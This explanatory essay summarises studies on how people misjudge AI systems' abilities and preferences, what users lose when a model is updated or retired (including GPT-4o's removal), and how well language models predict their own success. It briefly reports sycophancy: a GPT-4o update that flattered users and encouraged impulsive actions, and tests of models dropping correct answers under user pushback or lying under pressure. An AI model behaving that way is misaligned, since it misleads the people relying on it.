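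The person then delegates x if b is above a cut-off, which depends on how harmful mistakes are. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses α, delegating has an expected value of b − α(1 − b), which is positive when b exceeds α/(1 + α). The cut-off is 50% when a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, and 99% when it loses 99 times as much.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable kind that students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. After trying A, she correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic. After seeing B handle multivariable calculus, she assumes it can do all three:

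| | Questions delegated | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

System B is at least as good as system A on every question, yet a third of the answers the user gets from B are wrong. B also gives her 100 more right answers than A, so whether she is worse off with B depends on how much harm the errors do. If each error does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, her net gain is equal to 100 right answers with A and zero with B. If an error does less harm than a right answer does good, she is better off with B, even though she misjudges it.

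On a fixed list of questions, B could never score lower than A. The ranking can reverse only because the user chooses which questions to ask. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any such pair of models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of delegation would reverse the ranking, so they also had to find out how people actually generalize.

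### What 18,972 judgements showed

The study's participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

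In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives people no reason to change their estimate for an arithmetic question. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements. Because they favoured these pairs, the full set overstates how often people generalize.

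People's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed a belief and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. It also predicted that wrong answers would change a belief more often than right ones (46% of the time, compared with 32%). For example, someone who sees a model get a simple question about colours wrong may doubt its ability to answer chemistry questions, but would learn little about that ability from a correct answer.

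The researchers then used BERT's estimates of human beliefs to score eight models on how well their results matched what people would expect. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and stricter cut-offs give more weight to a model's mistakes. Three of the eight show the pattern (the figures in brackets are billions of parameters):

| Model | 50% cut-off | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
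| Llama-2 (70) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at a 50% cut-off and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. In their examples, Llama-2 kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

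The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the change in ranking suggests. GPT-4 led Alpaca by ten points at the loosest cut-off and trailed by about one at the strictest, 99%. At that cut-off, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and it implies that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Each score is based on only 500 sampled pairs, so the difference at 99% could be chance. The figures do support the claim that GPT-4's errors were no easier to anticipate than those of a much weaker model.

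The models tested are also old. The best models now score near the ceiling on MMLU, which supplied 57 of the 79 tasks, so a user who trusts them on such questions will be wrong much less often. The ranking of the eight models is of little use for judging current ones, but the framework still applies wherever abilities are uneven.

### Judging a machine as if it were a pupil

If a teenager can't add two fractions, a teacher will reasonably doubt that he can solve a quadratic equation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, a habit they call human projection. People who do this assume that a system has a single level of ability in a subject, and that what is hard for humans is hard for it too.

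For humans, both assumptions work quite well. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 20%. A teacher who starts at 50% and sees one answer should put the chance that the pupil is strong at:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 55% | 75% |
| Wrong answer | 5% | 33% |

When people judge each other, they infer low ability from a mistake on an easy problem and high ability from success on a hard one. The same inferences can be wrong for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult, but it failed about one problem in five whether or not people found it hard.

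They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's results, paying them for accuracy. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Its actual success rate was about the same across difficulty levels, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, the predicted success rate fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 for a person.

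Next, participants saw one of the answers and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. For every 10 points of difficulty in the problem they had seen, they raised their prediction by 1.6 points more after a success and lowered it by 0.8 points less after a failure. Between typical easy and hard problems in the experiment, the difference was about 13 points for successes and five for failures. As the theory predicts, people lowered their predictions more after mistakes on easier problems, but in this experiment difficulty had a much larger effect after a success.

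A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, gives better evidence on mistakes. Dewey matches each question to an answer that humans have already checked, so when it fails, it gives good advice on the wrong subject. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real failures that parents rated as equally useless, though one was odder than the other. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to put the seat, or recommend baby food.

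In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. For about half of the parents, the useless answers were odd, while the rest saw more understandable mistakes. Expected accuracy fell 80% more in the group that saw odd answers, and trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of that group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

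Both kinds of mistake came from the same chatbot, Dewey, and parents mostly found its answers useful, so neither group had more reason than the other to avoid it. The effect on later use was in the same direction but is based on very few people. Within three weeks, about six people (1.3%) in one group and about 15 (3.3%) in the other had asked Dewey a question.

Dreyfuss and Raux leave open whether projection is a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about how a chatbot works needs some initial basis for predicting what it can do, and tracking its success on each type of task separately would be slow. Projection works as long as the AI fails at the same tasks a person would.

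### Expecting AI to want what you want

Many of the decisions people delegate to AI have no right answer. How much of your savings to risk, for example, depends on how you feel about losing it. Before delegating that choice, you need to predict what the AI will choose as well as what it can do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people make such predictions, using 300 Americans in January 2025. Participants made nine choices with small sums at stake, such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) would choose on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus if they came close.

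In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the AI to choose more or less as they had. In the model that He and colleagues use, a person expects the AI to choose

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI's bias

The AI's bias is its choice minus the average person's. Someone who sees the AI accurately has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose you would bet 80 tokens, the average person would bet 50, and the AI bets 20, so its bias is −30. If ρ and r are both one half, you will expect the AI to bet 50.

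As a result, a more closely aligned AI can leave its users worse off, much as with the two mathematics models. Suppose the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the ideal, and a user who keeps a default loses 100 on average. The AI misses the ideal by 22, so delegating to it produces a loss of 484. A user who notices only half of this bias estimates the loss at 11², or 121, and keeps the default. If the developer then reduces the miss to 18, she estimates the loss at 81 and delegates, but the true loss is 324, more than three times what she lost on average with the default.

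That is a theoretical example, and the experiment didn't measure how much anyone lost by delegating. Newer models may also choose more like people, which would shrink the bias. He and his colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences for longer, because two users with opposite tastes can't both be right about the same reply. They found that people project their preferences onto other humans about as strongly as onto AI.

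### Time that users think they save

Users can also misjudge how often they use AI and how much time it saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with 24 short tasks, half of them easier versions of the others. The easy tasks included adding 27 and 56 and naming one Olympic medallist. When asked how they would prefer to do the easy tasks, participants chose AI 20% of the time. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot on the page and used it 38% of the time.

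Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. This is plausible, but their comparison is loose. They did not check any individual's forecast against that person's behaviour, and stating a preference isn't quite the same as predicting what one will do. The chatbot was also right below the answer box, and typing anything into it counted as use, even if the person was only curious.

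The result on time is stronger. Across all the tasks, people expected AI to save them 56 seconds, but it saved 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. They were quite accurate about how long they would take alone, but they expected working with AI to take 43 seconds, and it took 86. More than half of that time went on writing the prompt. On the easy tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 alone.

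METR found a similar illusion among experienced software developers. In a trial with early-2025 AI tools, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to how the tools perform. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true saving may have been larger.

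The first trial still shows that developers can be wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower, even when they have just done the work. A developer who finishes a job in two hours with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it, because they can't repeat the job without already knowing how to do it.

### Too late, then too much

These biases could make people slow to adopt AI after its abilities improve and then too quick to use it for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux show how in a theoretical model. Suppose a company has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and its manager believes that success on both comes from one underlying ability:

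| Success rate | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Earlier AI | 45% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Newer AI | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |

The best policy with either AI is to use it only for the hard tasks. But a manager who thinks in terms of a single ability judges only whether the AI is better or worse than her staff. In the simplest version of the theory, if she has results from both kinds of task, she compares the averages. The earlier AI looks worse than her staff, so she doesn't use it and loses its help on hard tasks. The newer AI's five-point improvement makes it look better than her staff, so she uses it for everything, and success on easy tasks drops from 80% to 50%.

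A manager who has rejected the earlier AI may not notice the improvement, because she no longer sees its results. For that reason, not using AI is always a stable choice in the theory. She will try it again only if something else prompts her to, such as a competitor's success or a new employee's habits.

People who start using AI may keep using it out of habit. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. On the next two easy tasks, where everyone could choose whether to use AI, those who had begun with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The group that began with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured these effects straight afterwards, so they might fade within a day.

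In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested the tendency to use an AI for every problem or for none. For each of 60 mathematics problems, participants chose either an AI or a random person to answer, and then saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, each participant had to assign ten problems of each type to the AI or a person. Assigning the easy ones to a person and the hard ones to the AI would solve the most, 14.4 of the 20 on average, compared with 13.2 using only the AI and 10.1 using only people.

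When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a humanlike presentation, 34% of participants gave it every problem. Projection may not be the only reason. A participant who tried the AI and a person on 15 easy problems each would see the AI do at least as well about three times in ten by luck alone. Trusting the AI too much was also less harmful here than refusing to use it, since participants lost 1.2 problems by the first mistake and 4.3 by the second. Under the theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI would never settle on a mixture, yet 55% correctly chose one. Most people seem to project only partly, so the swing from using AI too little to using it too much should be gentler than in the manager's case.

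### What feedback corrects

More experience with AI doesn't seem to be enough to judge it well. A study by He and colleagues found no sign that people who had used AI more were better at predicting its choices. In ordinary use, people rarely see what the AI would have chosen on a problem they handled themselves, or how long a delegated task would have taken by hand.

Changing how an AI is presented can help. Dreyfuss and Raux described the same AI to other participants as a "black box", with no name or humanlike features. The share who gave it everything fell from 34% to 15%, and the share who chose correctly rose from 55% to 73%. The second improvement is uncertain because the sample had only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the plainer description also reduced overuse but didn't lead to more correct choices. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems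 people found hard, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" for the smaller sample.

An AI system can also offer advice only when it is likely to help the user. Noti and Chen, cited by He et al., built such a system, and people made better decisions with it than with a version that always gave advice. This approach depends on the developer knowing when advice will help.

The most direct remedy is to keep separate scores for different kinds of task. The manager would then see the AI's 50% on easy tasks next to her staff's 80%, instead of one overall average. To find out whether AI saves time, she could copy METR and toss a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, then compare the times. Both methods require many tasks. With 15 of each kind, a gap of 30 points would usually show up, but a gap of 12 points often wouldn't, and the developer may replace the model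 before she has enough results to detect it.

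## What users must relearn when a system is updated

People who use an AI system learn over time which of its answers to trust. When the developer replaces the model, some of that knowledge goes out of date, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may go on trusting its predictions for them.

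### The compatibility score

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's habits. A compatible update is a new version that stays right wherever the old version was right, so nobody who trusted a correct answer before gets a wrong one now. Few updates manage this completely, so they also measure how close an update comes:

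compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors, and a score of 0 means it fails on everything the old version got right.

The payoffs in their experiment show how much an incompatible update can cost. A user earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. If she does the task herself, she always gets it right but earns nothing because of the time it takes. Accepting therefore pays only when she is more than 80% sure the AI's answer is right.

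Suppose the old version is right on 80 cases in 100, and she has learned exactly which 80. The new version is right on 85, but on only 68 of those 80, so its compatibility score is 0.85:

| | Answers accepted | Right | Wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, learned perfectly | 80 | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, old habits | 80 | 68 | 12 | $0.80 |
| New version, accepting everything | 100 | 85 | 15 | $1.00 |
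| New version, fully relearned | 85 | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

A user who keeps her old habits after the update earns less than someone who accepts every answer without thinking. The new version is right on 85% of the cases she used to accept and on 85% of those she used to reject (17 of 20), so her knowledge of the old version no longer helps her tell good answers from bad. Relearning is worth the effort, but even afterwards she earns only 20 cents more per 100 cases than she did before the update. Every 100 cases she handles with her old habits cost her $2.40, and she needs another 1,200 cases to earn that back.

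### An assistant called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a web game in which paid workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. They could only learn to recognise Marvin's errors, which might occur whenever an object was both blue and square.

At round 75 of the 150-round game, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For others, it narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. For the rest, a new pattern included objects Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

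Compatible updates raised the workers' scores. After the incompatible update, workers did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their performance later stabilised.

Because the game was short, workers had little time to benefit from the incompatible update. Even a worker who understood the new version perfectly from the start could have earned only about 15 cents more over the remaining 75 rounds. In a job that lasts years, a more accurate system has much longer to make up for the disruption. But relearning was also unusually easy in the game, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and workers saw the result of every decision, whereas the doctor might wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back.

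### Why retraining produces new errors

Incompatible updates are common when developers train a model again without trying to prevent them. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. They did this for three kinds of prediction and two kinds of classifier. All six replacements were better at ranking people by risk, but their compatibility scores were low:

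| Prediction | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The score of 0.40 should be read with some caution. A classifier can get better at ranking patients by risk and still label fewer of them correctly, depending on the cutoff between the two groups. If the first classifier was right more than 62.5% of the time, a score of 0.40 would mean its replacement was right less often overall. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than many routine updates. The other five scores still mean that the updated classifiers got wrong between a quarter and a half of the cases their predecessors got right.

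Standard training takes no account of what the previous version got right. It minimises a loss, L, which depends only on the correct answer and the new model's confidence in it. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + λD

D is the new model's loss on examples that the old model got right, and zero on all other examples. If λ, the weight on D, is 3, an error on a formerly correct example counts four times as much as any other error. At first, raising λ from zero makes the update more compatible and reduces accuracy only slightly, but beyond a certain point accuracy falls noticeably. Training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, partly because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable.

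The best value of λ depends on how quickly users relearn. Suppose the developer in the worked example could instead release a version that is right on 82 cases, including all of the original 80. Users who never changed their habits would earn $3.20 with it, compared with $0.80 from the more accurate version. Users who relearned everything would earn $3.28 instead of $3.40. The less accurate version would be better for most people who don't spend their time studying their software.

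### From classifiers to language models

Researchers who work on language call an error a negative flip when the old model was right and the new one is wrong. The worked example contains 12. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues describe a voice assistant that suddenly misunderstands a request someone often makes. They reduced such errors by blending the parameters of the old and new models, without losing the new model's extra accuracy.

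Large language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flips in updates within several model families, at rates above 60% in some cases. The number depends partly on scoring, since small changes in quality can register as flips on tasks such as summarising a dialogue. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, so a modest upgrade may bring users many new failures for few new successes. A small add-on trained for compatibility reduced the flips, by about 41% in one update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

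These methods require a test with right answers, but chatbot users also get used to a model's manner, which may have no right answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

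OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, all under the same name. A user could therefore have spent months learning how "GPT-4o" behaved without knowing that the company had replaced the model several times.

### What happens to old prompts

Users also learn how to word their requests, and a prompt that works well with one version may work badly or not at all with the next. Even when old prompts still work, they may not make full use of a better model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this matters. They gave 1,893 people a picture each and at least ten attempts to reproduce it with an image generator. Some people used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3. The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models and scored how closely the images matched the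 target:

| Prompts written by users of | Run on | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | (baseline) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 |

About half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from the model itself, using prompts written for DALL-E 2. The other half came from people adapting their prompts, mainly by adding descriptive detail. Their prompts were 24% longer on average. The longer prompts made no detectable difference on DALL-E 2, so a user of that model could have correctly concluded that extra detail was a waste of time. That user would have little reason to test the conclusion again after upgrading to DALL-E 3, where extra detail does help.

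Each person in this experiment used only one model, so nobody went through an update. The results show how much well-suited prompts help, but not how long a DALL-E 2 user would take to start writing them. People with no old habits learned to do so by trial and error in a session of about 22 minutes. The total difference between the models was also fairly small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and language models may differ from image generators.

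Developers can try to spare users the trouble by adapting their prompts automatically, but this can make the results worse. Jahani and colleagues had a third group use DALL-E 3 with its normal setting, in which a language model silently rewrites each prompt before the image generator receives it. The rewriting eliminated 58% of the gain from the better model. It often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning, which may matter little when someone wants any attractive picture but does matter when they want a particular one.

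### The day GPT-4o disappeared

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users' old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent, according to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Consumers had no transition period, but software developers could still use the old models through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to a model.

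Many users were furious. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's traits, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

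Some of the first complaints about GPT-5 were about a fault in the automatic switch that chose which version of the model would answer each request. The switch broke on launch day, and Altman said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users were still angry after the fault ended. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after major releases. After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. Complaints about removed features and unreliability fell substantially only after OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

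Users welcome some upgrades. Around the release of Anthropic's Claude 4, positive posts rose by 5.3 points and negative ones fell by 10.5, as a coding tool that had been hard to get became widely available. GPT-4o disappointed many people when it came out in 2024, because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most users couldn't yet try. Posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase Rahimzadeh and colleagues found for any topic. Fifteen months later, users protested because OpenAI had removed the model.

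Users who protested the removal of GPT-4o objected to more than having to learn a new tool. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 #keep4o posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, while 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. One person who ran a creative business called the model's removal without notice "a huge blow". Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%).

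Wu found a similar balance in 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 31% its style or the quality of its replies. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together. A compatibility score counts only right answers, so it would not measure most of these reasons.

However, hashtags attract the people who care most. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Someone who had lost only a few good prompts would probably have rewritten them without joining a protest. The posts also don't show that the new model was colder. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no earlier published study had measured the claims behind the protest.

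OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The figure probably understates demand, because only paying users could choose the restored model. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. Some people who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations may have stopped choosing it because they could no longer count on getting it.

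### Trust that lasts too long

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI system after an update had made it perform worse. This is compatible with the GPT-5 protests, which might suggest that users are quick to turn against a new version. A change of tone is obvious in almost every reply, whereas people notice a new kind of error only when they check.

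Users can also be slow to learn how accurate a system is. In an experiment with several tasks, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to correct for an AI's misleading statements of confidence, but they received repeated feedback. Neither experiment tested a new version of a system.

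Even someone who keeps perfect records can be slow to adjust if they don't know about the update. Suppose a user has seen the old version get all 40 cases of some kind right, and the new version gets only half of them right. If she adds the new results to the old ones, the average doesn't fall below 80%, her cut-off for accepting its answers, for about 27 more cases. With the payoffs from the Marvin game, she would lose about $1.60 on those cases. If she knew the model had changed, she could start a new record and would probably notice the problem within the first few cases.

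### Notes, pinned versions and overlap

Release notes are the easiest remedy. Even a note that says only that the model has changed gives users a date from which to start a new record of its performance. The participants in Massey and Wu's urn experiments never had that information. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that telling users about an update can help restore their trust after failures, though this is useful only if the new version deserves it. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and describe known limitations.

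A note can't describe a problem that the developer hasn't found, though. OpenAI's automated tests had missed the flattery, and the company had overruled expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. Bansal and colleagues add that a retrained model can change in so many small ways that nobody could summarise them clearly. Users may not have time to study frequent updates anyway.

Version pinning lets a user stay on a fixed version of a model and so avoid surprises. OpenAI offers this through its API, where some models have dated copies called snapshots. Users can pin only the versions a developer chooses to preserve. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. The newest GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024, and in February 2026 the company withdrew the undated API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates.

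Staying on an old version also has drawbacks. Willison notes that many people had used GPT-4o for a year simply because it was the default, so they missed the improvements in newer models. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, which is a reason not to keep it available indefinitely to the people most attached to it.

A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches before the developer notices. How well this works depends on what the developer measures. OpenAI tried the flattering version on a small group first, and the results looked good because people liked it. Users who accept wrong answers out of habit won't report them. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman told reporters the launch had taught OpenAI a lesson about changing a product for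 so many users in a single day. But even if OpenAI had spread the upgrade over a month, each person would still have lost GPT-4o overnight.

Each user would benefit more from a period when everyone can use both versions, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition where possible. OpenAI has moved in this direction by giving ChatGPT users notice in its *Model release notes*, 30 days before it retired GPT-4.5 in June 2026 and 90 days before it retired o3 in August. During such a period, an organisation can run its past cases through both versions and calculate a compatibility score for its own work. If the old version got 80 cases right and the new one gets 68 of those right, the score is 0.85, plus or minus about 0.08. Its staff could also learn from the 12 failures where to stop trusting the new version.

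## How AI systems estimate their own abilities

An AI agent estimates its own ability when it accepts a coding job, picks a tool for it and reports that the work is done. Chatbots also tell people what AI can and can't do. A model's expectation here means the probability it gives when asked, or the one its choices imply, whether or not it has anything like a belief.

People revise their expectations of themselves from experience. A translator who botches a legal contract will be warier of the next one, even a month later, though she may adjust too much or too little, as people did in the urn experiments. A language model's parameters, also called weights, stay fixed once training ends, so failing at a task afterward doesn't change them. The model's estimate of its own abilities can change only if someone puts new information in the prompt, the model gets feedback during a task, or the developer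 retrains it.

### What the training text leaves out

A model learns from text written before it existed, so what that text says about AI describes earlier systems. The text also stops at a training cut-off. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2025 as the cut-off for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic announced Mythos about eight months later. If a user had asked GPT-5.4 that week whether AI could take over a corporate network, the model would have had to rely on older evidence unless it searched the web.

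Users can't easily allow for this, because a model may misstate its own cut-off. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found models that gave a cut-off earlier than their real one but also invented events from long after their training. Some appeared to have several partial cut-offs, possibly from different stages of training. In one example, a model gave health advice based on older, less protective limits without warning that they might have changed.

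A developer can use the prompt to give a model facts from after its training cut-off. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the standing instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cut-off was November 2024. A developer could also add a model's latest test results to the prompt. The model can use these results only while they remain there, and someone has to keep them up to date.

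Models make limited use of such information, though. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how nine models behaved in nine sets of tests, for example how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, then asked each model to predict its own rates. When models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.19 when they saw their own record in related situations, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when they saw the same questions and were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour. The models seem to have been describing a typical AI assistant when asked about themselves.

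Most of these tests covered tendencies such as lying under pressure. On the one test of ability, models mostly did poorly on the same subjects, so little in the results was specific to any one model. Other models' actual results predicted a model's results on that test with a correlation of 0.83.

### Two ways to be wrong about success

Researchers use "calibration" for how closely a model's stated probabilities match its actual success rates, and "discrimination" for how well those probabilities separate its successes from its failures. Suppose a model solves half its tasks but estimates an 80% chance of success on every one. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and its estimates don't show which tasks it will fail. A second model also solves half its tasks, but it estimates 85% for the ones it will solve and 75% for the rest. It is just as overconfident on average, but a user could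 use its estimates to separate its successes from its failures perfectly.

They often measure discrimination with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The first model scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1.

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though calibration worsened when one option was replaced with "none of the above". The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before proposing one. These predictions separated questions the models could answer from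 those they couldn't when the questions were of the kind used in training, but they were poorly calibrated on new kinds. The predicted probability of knowing the answer rose when the prompt contained a relevant source, as it should when a model receives useful new information.

These were mostly short questions, and the researchers read probabilities from the model or from an added component instead of asking the model for its opinion in conversation. An agent that must edit several files and run programs has a harder prediction to make, because any of dozens of steps could go wrong.

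### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

They then tested whether experience helped. A model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for each task it accepted and solved and losing $1 for each one it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each offer had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer. Earlier offers and results stayed in the prompt. The researchers ran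 512 such sequences.

By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Both models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the problem was the estimates. Sonnet 3.5's profits rose mainly because it became more cautious, since it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

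All the models were still overconfident at the ninth offer, which Barkan and colleagues treat as a failure to learn fully from experience. That standard is demanding, because some overconfidence after eight tasks is compatible with Bayes' rule. Someone who starts with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as ten earlier tasks would justify, should lower it to 67%, not 50%, after four successes and four failures. Barely lowering it, though, would be hard to defend.

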